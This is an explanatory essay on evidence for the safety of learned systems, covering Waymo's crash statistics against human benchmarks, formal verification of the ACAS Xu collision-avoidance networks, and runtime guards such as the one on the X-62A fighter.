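n = −ln(1 − C) ÷ r

In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads. A driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its death rate is lower than that (−ln(0.05), which is about 3, divided by 1.09 per 100 million miles).

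This would show only that the fleet was no worse than human drivers, and one death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Proving an improvement usually takes much longer, because the developer has to distinguish between two similar rates. If h is the human rate and f is the fleet's lower rate, the distance needed is roughly:

n = f × (2.49 ÷ (h − f))²

The figure 2.49 corresponds to 95 per cent confidence and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real improvement. Because the formula squares the gap between the two rates, halving a small gap roughly quadruples the driving distance needed.

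| What the developer wants to show about deaths | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| The rate is no worse than the human rate, after no deaths | 275 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion |
| The rate is lower, if it is truly 20 per cent lower | 11 billion |
| The rate is lower, if it is truly 5 per cent lower | 215 billion |

Large improvements take fewer miles to prove. If a fleet's death rate were 80 per cent below the human rate, about 580 million miles would very probably be enough to show that it was lower. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a developer could prove a 20 per cent reduction in the injury rate in 161 million miles.

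Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety", because 100 cars running day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover even 275 million miles. Waymo says its much larger fleet now drives more than 4 million miles a week, which would cover 275 million in about 16 months. At that pace, 11 billion miles would still take more than 50 years. Their calculation was also about proving safety before release, but Waymo built up its driverless miles on public roads, largely while running a taxi service. Passengers and other road users bore the risk while the company gathered the evidence.

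### Waymo's results

Waymo's latest peer-reviewed comparison covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) sorted crashes into 11 types. Waymo's cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers would have had (95 per cent confidence interval: 87 to 99 per cent). In the same type of crash, they had 91 per cent fewer airbag deployments (76 to 98 per cent). The cars did not do significantly worse than humans in any of the 11 types.

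Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. Its cars drove 92.1 million miles in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. The crash figures include every crash in which a Waymo car made contact, whoever was at fault.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
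|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79 to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
| Injury, vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94 to 98% |
| Injury, one vehicle behind another | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36 to 58% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84 to 97% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74 to 94% |

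Waymo gives the counts for each type of injury crash. The totals in the first three rows are calculated from Waymo's percentages, and the intervals are rough estimates that treat the human rates as exact.

Almost half of Waymo's injury crashes were rear-end collisions. The Waymo was probably the car in front in many of these, since the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, found that Waymo's cars rarely rear-end other vehicles.

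### How Waymo estimates what human drivers would have done

Waymo calculates a human crash rate from police-recorded crashes and state estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. It also counts the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Every crash involving a Waymo car counts against Waymo's mileage, so the fair comparison is with the rate of crashed vehicles.

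The next adjustment is for location, because some parts of a city are more dangerous than others. Suppose that drivers have six injury crashes per million miles in a city's centre and two in its suburbs, and that people do 20 per cent of their driving in the centre. The city's average is then 2.8. If a taxi fleet does 70 per cent of its driving in the centre, human drivers with the same split would average 4.8. A fleet with two crashes per million miles would have a crash rate 29 per cent below the city average, but 58 per cent below that of people driving in the same places. Waymo uses the second comparison, which seems right.

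Human drivers also do not report every crash, while federal rules require Waymo to report all its injury crashes. Waymo assumes that police never hear about 32 per cent of human injury crashes and raises the human rate to compensate. Even without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent. Waymo does not correct the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, so its figures for those may slightly understate its advantage.

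Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo still cannot adjust its comparison with human drivers for the time of day because the mileage data are annual averages. The correction for unreported crashes is a national estimate, and reporting may vary from city to city. Kalra and Paddock add that the human benchmark changes over time, since the American traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because of better vehicle design.

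These uncertainties could change the size of Waymo's advantage but are unlikely to remove it. Waymo's cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against an estimated 3.77 for human drivers. The human estimate would have to be more than five times too high for the two rates to be equal.

### What other researchers found

Waymo chose the comparison, so it is useful that the IIHS made a different one. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read companies' federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates, crashes away from public roads and incidents that were not crashes. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22 per cent of the remaining 736 to the police. Of the crashes they judged reportable, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars.

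The Waymo cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles of driving. The rate for human drivers in the same areas was 4.06, according to Smart Cities Dive, a trade publication. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower, and its rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower, which is close to Waymo's own figure. Its cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 per cent less often and were rear-ended 40 per cent less often.

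IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than people's in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. It was 4 per cent higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles. The San Francisco figure is surprising because Waymo's own data show a 90 per cent reduction in injury crashes there, the largest among its three biggest markets. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the gap may come from inconsistencies in which crashes people report to police. This is plausible, since minor crashes make up most of the IIHS total and are the ones people most often fail to report. Such underreporting also makes Waymo's advantage in minor crashes much less certain than its advantage in injury crashes.

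The IIHS study used an independent method but relied on Waymo's own mileage and crash reports. The researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo because other companies do not publish their driverless mileage in a usable form. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) needs no mileage data because it compares the mix of crash types. If a fleet has largely stopped crashing at intersections, such crashes should make up a smaller share of its total than they do for human drivers. The study's findings were consistent with Waymo's results, but this method cannot show whether the total number of crashes is high or low.

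Insurance claims provide a third kind of evidence. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage than human drivers and 92 per cent fewer for injuries. Injured people and their insurers have a financial reason to make claims, so this evidence does not depend on a company's description of a crash. But the study was not fully independent, because Waymo was involved in it.

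### Is the average driver the right comparison?

Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that Waymo's advantage may mostly show the value of modern automatic braking, because the average human driver may be distracted or in an old car.

Swiss Re tested part of this by comparing Waymo with human drivers in cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo still had 86 per cent fewer property claims and 90 per cent fewer injury claims. Automatic braking could not explain a difference that large. By Waymo's figures, automatic braking prevents about half of the crashes in which a car runs into the vehicle ahead. These are about a quarter of all crashes, so it would reduce the total by only about an eighth.

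It is harder to compare Waymo with sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. But if their injury-crash rate were half the average, Waymo's would still be about 64 per cent lower than theirs. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), an early study of San Francisco, Chen and Shladover compared automated cars with people driving for ride-hailing companies. They found that cars being tested with a safety driver crashed about as often as the human drivers. This does not contradict Waymo's driverless record, because the test cars were supervised. Comparisons need to specify both the human drivers and the automated cars' stage of development.

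Another doubt is that robotaxis often drive with nobody inside to injure. This probably explains a little of the reduction in injuries, but it cannot explain much, because airbags deploy even in empty cars, and crashes with airbag deployments fell by the same 82 per cent.

### Deaths are still too few

Waymo does not compare deaths separately because, it says, its cars have not driven enough miles. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, an Arizona news article, found one death in the federal crash reports for June 2025 to May 2026. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell into the road. An oncoming car then hit the motorcyclist and drove off.

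Waymo's category for serious injuries also includes deaths, so its record up to June 2026 contains at most three fatal crashes. Waymo could have others it has not yet counted, because it marks the severity of a crash as unknown until it obtains the police report.

At the human rate that RAND used, 271 million miles would result in about three deaths. Average drivers would have one or none over that distance about 21 per cent of the time, and three or fewer about two-thirds of the time. Waymo's record on deaths is therefore consistent with either a rate well below the human one or a similar rate. The comparison is also loose because RAND's figure includes rural roads and freeways.

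The fall in serious injuries suggests that Waymo's cars also cause fewer deaths, since serious injuries and deaths usually have similar causes. Waymo adds that its software does not drink, text or speed. The company has simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent of crashes when it replaced the other driver.

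This makes it likely that Waymo's cars would prevent many of the deaths that human drivers cause. It is much weaker evidence about deaths that only software would cause. A car that drove into a road crew at speed might kill several people without any earlier minor injuries as a warning.

### A record of many versions

Waymo combines the miles driven on all its software releases. It argues that separating them by release would leave too few crashes in each group, and that researchers routinely combine different manufacturers' systems when they study technologies such as automatic braking. Because the fleet has grown, recent releases account for most of the miles.

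Waymo reported 82 per cent fewer injury crashes after about 170 million miles, and the same figure after 220 million and 271 million. Since the software changed throughout, this consistency is fairly good evidence that a typical release does not make the cars much worse overall. But each total includes all the earlier miles, so a recent decline in safety would show up only slowly.

Waymo's fleet is large enough that the company could check recent releases separately. The fleet drives 15 million miles in about four weeks and, at its present rate, should have about 10 injury crashes in that time. If a new release doubled the rate, Waymo would probably notice within those four weeks. Crashes that cause serious injuries are much rarer. Even if a release made them ten times as common, the fleet would have only one or two in four weeks, which Waymo could easily mistake for bad luck.

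### What an average can hide

After the IIHS study, Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety offices, said people should judge driverless cars on millions of miles of data, "not by overreactions caused by a single viral video", according to Smart Cities Dive. He is right that a video cannot show how often something happens, but it can reveal a dangerous behaviour that an average hides. Suppose human drivers and a robotaxi fleet each drive 100 million miles in the same city.

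| Invented injury crashes per 100 million miles | Human drivers | Robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting a road worker | 2 | 12 |
| All others | 375 | 55 |
| Total | 377 | 67 |

A hypothetical robotaxi fleet has 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, as Waymo's does, but is six times as dangerous to road workers. If a new software release doubled the danger to road workers, the fleet's injury crashes would rise from 67 to 79. That would still be 79 per cent fewer than human drivers have, and the increase would be small enough to be chance.

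Waymo reduces this problem by publishing results for each type of crash, but poor results for road workers could still go unnoticed in the figure for all pedestrians. Dividing the results into narrower groups would help, though each group would contain fewer crashes, making its crash rate less certain.

Some dangerous behaviour never appears in crash records. Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses and into freeway work zones without hitting anyone, so these failures didn't affect its injury rate. According to *Data*, federal crash reports contained no incidents related to freeway construction in Phoenix, where some of those work zones were. Infobae reports Koopman's criticism that a company can use overall safety figures as publicity that plays down rare situations and minor incidents. The figures can be used that way, but they are also accurate evidence about injury rates. It is a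 mistake to use them to judge how the cars behave around school buses.

### How far the record applies elsewhere

A crash record is direct evidence only about the roads, weather and software that produced it, but it can support predictions about similar places. A prediction based on Waymo's other cities, of about 80 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, would have been roughly right in Atlanta. Waymo's cars had about 7 injury crashes there in 8.6 million miles, compared with an expected 56 for human drivers, a reduction of 87 per cent. They had no crashes with serious injuries, but human drivers would have had only about two over that distance, so this adds very little evidence.

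Like Waymo's other markets, Atlanta gets little snow, so the record cannot show how the cars would brake on ice or recognise a lane under slush. The company's good record on city streets also did not show that its cars would drive into closed freeway lanes.

A company can build a safety record for common harms in a new city quite quickly. If its cars really have 82 per cent fewer injury crashes there than human drivers, about 2 million miles would almost certainly be enough to show that they do better. A hundred cars, each driving 1,000 miles a week, could cover that in 20 weeks. The company could start with a small fleet and expand once it had the results. But 2 million miles would provide almost no information about deaths, and the cars might never encounter the situation that the software handles worst. The company would need evidence other than its mileage record to assess those risks.

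## ACAS Xu: proving how an aircraft collision-avoidance network behaves

Engineers can prove mathematically that some small neural networks behave in a stated way for every input in a stated range, which no mileage record can show. This is called formal verification. Researchers often test verification methods on a set of networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises an unmanned aircraft when to turn away from another aircraft.

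### From a lookup table to 45 networks

Large airliners carry an older collision-avoidance system, TCAS. For a newer one, ACAS X, engineers calculated the best advice for a very large number of situations in advance and stored it in a lookup table. The table for ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, takes up more than 2 gigabytes, according to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017). That is a lot for the certified computers on an aircraft, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce the table's advice in less than 3 megabytes. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reports that the networks performed as well as the table in simulations.

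The system uses seven inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the intruder's heading, the speed of each aircraft, the time until they are no longer safely separated in height, and the previous advice. It can advise a weak turn (1.5 degrees per second) or a strong turn (3 degrees per second) to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is necessary.

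The researchers trained 45 separate networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time. Each network takes the other five pieces of information as inputs and scores the five possible advisories, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. A network has 300 internal units in six layers and about 13,000 parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

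One property that the networks should have is that they never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close, straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. Let ρ be the distance in feet, θ the direction of the intruder in radians (0 is straight ahead), ψ its heading relative to the aircraft's own (π is head-on), and v the speeds in feet per second. Katz and colleagues wrote the property roughly as follows:

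If 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v(own) ≥ 980 and v(intruder) ≥ 960, then the score for "clear of conflict" is not the lowest.

Testing cannot prove this. If engineers tried 100 values of each of the five inputs, they would have to run the network 10 billion times, and it could still give the wrong advice for values between the ones they tried.

### A bound worked by hand

The units in these networks are rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU passes a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into zero, so it is either "on" or "off". An invented network with two inputs and two such units is small enough to verify by hand. Its inputs, x₁ and x₂, lie between 0 and 1.

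h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

y = h₁ − h₂

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the output y never exceeds 0.5. The simplest method is to calculate a range for each number in the network, starting from the inputs. Since x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, h₁ lies between 0 and 1. Since x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, so does h₂. The output is therefore at least 0 − 2 = −2 and at most 1 − 0 = 1.

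This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property. For y to reach 1, h₁ would have to be 1 and h₂ would have to be 0, but the first requires x₁ to be 1 and the second requires it to be 0. The calculation includes this impossible case because it treats the two units as if they had separate inputs.

The engineer can tighten the bound by considering the first unit's on and off cases separately. In each case, the unit's output is a linear function of its input, which the engineer can combine with the rest of the network.

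| First unit | When | Output y | Range of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | x₁ ≥ x₂ | (x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂) = −2x₂ | −2 to 0 |
| Off | x₁ ≤ x₂ | 0 − (x₁ + x₂) | −2 to 0 |

The output never exceeds 0 in either case, so the property holds for all infinitely many possible inputs. The second unit does not need splitting, because its input is never negative.

### How Reluplex reduced the work

Two units can have at most four combinations of on and off. Each further unit doubles that maximum, so 300 units can have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, too many for any computer to check one by one. Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast for every network.

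Their program, Reluplex, avoids most of the splitting. It searches for a counterexample, an input in the stated range that breaks the property. If it rules out every possibility, the property holds. Reluplex builds on the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. It starts with trial values for all the numbers in the network and temporarily allows some of them to be inconsistent. For example, a unit might have an input of 0 and an output of 0.5. The program corrects one inconsistency at a time, and splits a unit into its two cases only after correcting it five times.

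Reluplex also keeps tightening the range of each number. When a range shows that a unit must be on or must be off, Reluplex can skip the other case, as with the second unit in the invented network. Katz and colleagues found that after Reluplex had split about a tenth of the units, the ranges often showed whether each of the others was on or off. For the head-on property, Reluplex needed about 1,240 splits per network on average.

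The Reluplex paper compares Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions about two of the networks, with a four-hour limit per question. The best of the five answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, taking 93 seconds on the slowest.

### What it proved

The main test covered ten properties, some for a single network and some for most or all of the 45.

| Property | Result | Computing time |
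|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | Proved for 41 networks, out of time on 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder close, ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 | 8 hours |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | Proved for 1 | 5 hours |
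| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | Out of time on 1 | Not reported |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | False for 1 | 11 hours |

The counterexample to the last property in the table revealed a real fault, an input for which the network's advice differed from the lookup table's. Simulations had already shown a discrepancy of this kind, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. The old proofs don't apply to a retrained network because its parameters are different, but engineers can run the same checks again.

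Katz and colleagues report that the behavior behind the 35 failures of the second property, by contrast, was later judged acceptable. The networks have a strong tendency to repeat their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. That judgment may well be right, since an aircraft that keeps changing direction has problems of its own. But it means that the property was wrong rather than the networks, and engineers who revise a property after seeing it fail need a reason for the change that does not depend on the failure.

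The proofs themselves are also slightly uncertain, because Reluplex rounds numbers to avoid exact arithmetic, which would be much slower. It checks that the accumulated error stays small, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct answer.

### From one answer to a whole encounter

Each of these proofs covers a single answer from a single network, and one correct answer may do very little to protect the aircraft. At the speeds in the head-on property, the two aircraft close at roughly 1,940 feet per second or more, so from 1,800 feet apart they meet in less than a second. Even a strong turn would change the aircraft's heading by less than 3 degrees in that time. If they are at the same altitude, the correct advice comes too late. Whether they collide depends on the advice given during the preceding minute or so and on how the aircraft moved in response.

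Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed whole encounters. They assumed that the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows all advice immediately, and the intruder flies straight at a constant speed. These assumptions favour the system, so if it is unsafe under them, it is very unlikely to be safe under worse conditions.

To make the problem manageable, the researchers divided positions, speeds and headings into small cells and rounded every situation to the nearest cell before running the network. They then worked backwards from every possible near-collision, with the aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally and at the same height. For each one, they calculated where both aircraft could have been one second earlier and whether the networks would have given the advice that led there. They repeated this until no earlier situation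 was possible or the aircraft were more than 10 nautical miles apart, which is beyond the system's range. If the aircraft got that far apart, the researchers had found an encounter that starts normally and ends in a near-collision.

The method usually found one in under a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed such encounters on the original networks, without rounding, the aircraft still came too close. In one, the unmanned aircraft was already moving away from the path of a faster intruder behind it, and the system turned it back into that path. In another, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near-collision. At that moment the intruder crossed directly behind the aircraft, where the angle that gives its direction jumps from −π to π. The directions on either side of the jump are almost identical, but the network receives very different numbers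 for them. Bak and Tran call this jump a strong candidate for the root cause, which is a better explanation than investigators could give for the changing labels in Uber's car.

Random testing would have found such cases slowly. In batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters between aircraft at the same altitude, Bak and Tran found an average of 17 near-collisions per batch. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, they found about one near-collision in every 14 batches. The networks had looked as good as the table in earlier simulations, which measured how often near-collisions happened overall. A system can do well on that measure and still cause a collision that would not have happened without it.

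These networks were early prototypes. Bak and Tran did not analyse the original table that the networks learned to copy, so the bad advice may come from that table or from the training.

Bak and Tran did prove safety under narrower conditions. If the unmanned aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, the networks with rounded inputs never lead it into a near-collision. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. But 1,000 feet per second is about 680 mph, faster than most drones fly, and at 964 feet per second they found another near-collision. The proof also applies only if the aircraft actually rounds the inputs. They suggest that rounding could suit certification, since a network with rounded inputs behaves like a large lookup table.

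*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) proposes storing the table without a neural network, as a diagram of yes-or-no questions that merges repeated parts. If the diagram fits on the aircraft's computer and can be evaluated quickly enough, engineers would have no learned component to verify.

### What current tools can prove

Verification tools have become much faster since 2017. Researchers compare them in an annual competition, which eight teams entered in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and eleven in 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that three of that year's tools answered all 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks, including those on which Reluplex had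 run out of time, within the limit of 116 seconds per question. Reluplex had needed about ten days of computing for the questions it could answer, whereas the 2026 limits add up to six hours, though the newer tools also run on more powerful hardware.

The competition also included much larger networks. The results below are those of the best tool for each group.

| Network's task | Parameters | Property | Proved | False | Undecided |
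|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advice | 13,000 each | The ten properties from 2017 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Guiding a taxiing aircraft from camera images | 203,000 | The control output stays close to a simple formula | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Estimating the distance to a vehicle ahead | 500,000 to 68 million | The estimate stays close to the intended distance | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Recognising road signs | 905,000 to 1.8 million | Small pixel changes do not alter the label | 0 | 36 | 9 |
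| Recognising everyday objects | 138 million | Small pixel changes do not alter the label | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Size is not the only obstacle, since the largest network in the table has a perfect record and the road-sign networks have the worst. Some of the questions about the largest network were much easier because they concerned a change to a single pixel. The road-sign networks also use a coarser kind of unit that saves computing power. Two of the three recognised more than 95 per cent of German road signs in ordinary tests. But for most of the photographs and sizes of change in the competition, the best tool found an altered version that a network got wrong.

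Anyone who relies on a proof must also trust the program that produced it. In 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner made one such error. Vibecheck, which came second, made none, although its developers had an AI system, Claude Code, write it over two months. The organisers hope eventually to require each tool to produce a proof that others can check, so that nobody has to trust the tool.

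### When there is no formula to prove

Engineers could write the ACAS Xu properties because the network's inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so "close and straight ahead" translates directly into numbers. A camera network receives the brightness of thousands or millions of pixels, and engineers have no formula for which combinations show a pedestrian.

Researchers usually prove something weaker. They take a photograph the network labels correctly and show that the label stays the same after any small change to the pixels. This protects against some kinds of camera noise and deliberate tampering, but a proof about one photograph of a man on a crossing does not cover a woman in a wheelchair at dusk. The changes can also be extremely small. In one group of questions in the 2026 competition, the tools had to show that a network still recognised an object indoors after the camera moved by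 distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. The best tools proved this in 93 of 100 cases.

The distance-estimating networks in the table offer a partial solution. One network generates a picture of a vehicle at a chosen distance, with four more numbers to vary the surroundings, and another estimates the distance from the picture. Verification tools treat the two as a single network whose inputs are a few meaningful numbers, much like those of ACAS Xu. But the pictures are at most 64 pixels wide, and each check covers only a small range of distances and surroundings. The proof also applies only to pictures that the first network can generate, so it does not cover fog if that network never generates a vehicle in fog.

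In a car with separate components, engineers could try to prove that the planner always brakes for an object in its path within a certain distance. Such a proof would not have saved Elaine Herzberg if it had assumed that the planner received a correct prediction of her path, because Uber's planner did not. An end-to-end network may have no separate planner to verify. When engineers cannot prove how a learned controller behaves, they can still put a simpler, checked guard around it.

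### Aviation rules in preparation

Aviation authorities have not yet settled what evidence to require for a learned component. Under existing standards, engineers must trace each requirement to code, which they cannot do for a trained network. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, has worked on this problem since 2019. It described the problem in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) and is now writing a standard for developing aircraft systems that use machine learning, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 at SAE.

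The standard's publication date is uncertain. Slides from August 2025 by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave a target of June 2026, while the working group's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, listed the standard as a draft due by 31 December 2026. The page also describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", but ACAS Xu's networks always give the same output for the same input. The difficulty is predicting their output for inputs that nobody has tried.

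The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first regulatory proposal on AI in November 2025. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (Aviación al Día, 2025) reports that it prepares for AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works together with them (Level 2). These are not the SAE levels for cars, and neither gives AI full control. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal in 2026 would apply the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. EASA (2026) still presented the 2025 document as a proposal in a paper for a September 2026 meeting of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities.

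Some companies are already preparing evidence of this kind. Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft systems, worked with EASA on a 2023 report about formal methods for learned components. It also gave the competition three networks that estimate how long a mechanical part will last. In 2026, several tools settled all 62 properties posed for these networks, proving 45 and finding counterexamples to 17. These estimates are a sensible place to start, because engineers can state in numbers how they should change when a sensor reading changes, and a mechanic can still inspect the part.

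## Learned controllers inside a checked guard: a fighter aircraft and data-centre cooling

Engineers cannot yet prove much about a large learned controller, but they can limit what it does. A runtime guard is a simpler system that monitors the controller and takes over when it is about to break a limit. If the guard is sound, engineers don't have to predict everything the controller will do. The US Air Force has used this approach to let learned software fly a fighter aircraft, and Google has used it to let such software run the cooling in its data centres.

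### How a guard takes over in time

Many guards follow a design called Simplex, which engineers first used to try out new controllers on safety-critical machines, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). An untrusted controller, often a learned one, runs the system until a monitor predicts that the system is about to break a limit. A switching rule then hands control to a simpler, thoroughly checked controller, which may perform less well but keeps the system safe.

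The untrusted controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out over Arizona in May 2016 while turning his F-16 at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. It needed to detect only that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, not that the pilot was unconscious.

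The hardest part of the design is usually the switching rule. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph has not yet hit anything, but no guard can save it. The guard therefore has to keep the system within the smaller set of situations from which the backup can still prevent harm.

Suppose a learned controller is driving a car at 22 metres per second (49 mph), 40 metres behind a car travelling at 20 metres per second. The guard's backup is full braking. The guard assumes that the car in front might brake at 8 metres per second squared at any moment, while its own car can brake at only 6. It also allows 0.4 seconds for its next check and for the brakes to take effect. During that time the learned controller might accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, bringing the car to 22.8 metres per second.

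| Part of the calculation | Working | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Distance travelled before the brakes take effect | 22 × 0.4 + ½ × 2 × 0.4² | 9.0 |
| Braking distance of the following car | 22.8² ÷ (2 × 6) | 43.3 |
| Braking distance of the car in front, subtracted | 20² ÷ (2 × 8) | −25.0 |
| Gap needed | | 27.3 |

The gap is shrinking by 2 metres every second, so it will reach 27.3 metres in about 6.4 seconds. The guard must take over by then to guarantee stopping in time. One second later, the gap would be 2 metres too short, and if the car in front then braked as hard as possible, the following car would hit it at about 11 mph.

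This calculation does not depend on how the learned controller works. Hobbs and colleagues therefore argue that checking a guard does not become harder as the controller becomes more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the check when they change the controller. This is a large advantage over Waymo's repeated reviews. But they also say that engineers who use a guard should still have some confidence in the controller. A guard enforces only the limits engineers thought of, and a controller that keeps triggering it will make little progress on its task.

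Taking over also carries risks. A car that brakes fully in traffic may be hit from behind, so a better guard would first ease off the accelerator. Someone must also decide when the learned controller may resume. According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), the backup in the traditional design stays in charge for good. The paper proposes handing control back once it is safe, and using the learned controller's mistakes to retrain it. Retraining could make the guard step in less often, and the guard would still protect against any new faults it introduces.

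### The X-62A: learned software in a fighter

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test flight control systems. In December 2022 it began flying under the control of learned programs, known as agents. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran most of this work in its Air Combat Evolution programme.

The programme had started in simulation. The winning agent from a 2020 contest between eight research teams beat an Air Force F-16 pilot 5–0, according to Johns Hopkins APL, the laboratory that built the simulator. Developers trained such agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward for good results. One entrant, described in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), learned several specialised ways of fighting and switched between them during the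 fight.

Shield AI, which supplied agents for the real flights, says its agents fought millions of simulated dogfights a day, and the best ones then faced stronger opponents. The company's *Autonomy for the World* gives some of its standards for letting an agent fly. The agent had to win more than 90 per cent of the fights in which it started on the attack, and lose fewer than 10 per cent of those in which it started on the defensive. It also had to stay above 10,000 feet and at least 1,000 feet from other aircraft, with almost no violations. Agents that passed in simulation went through ground tests with real aircraft hardware before flying under supervision.

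#### What protected the aircraft

The X-62A already had a guard that the Air Force had proved in the late 1990s. The Air Current, an aviation news site, reports that the guard monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands it to a human safety pilot. The Air Force left the guard unchanged when it installed the agents. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, called the agents "completely unproven robots", but said that no test was riskier than an ordinary F-16 flight.

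The guard also let engineers change the agents quickly. An official told the Air Force Research Laboratory that because of the safety trips, a team could fly an agent, change it and fly the new version within hours without raising airworthiness concerns. Engineers reprogrammed agents almost daily during the test periods, according to The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*. Across 21 flights up to September 2023, the programme made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. No one could have given each version the review that an airliner's software receives, and the Air Force relied largely on one guard that it had tested for decades.

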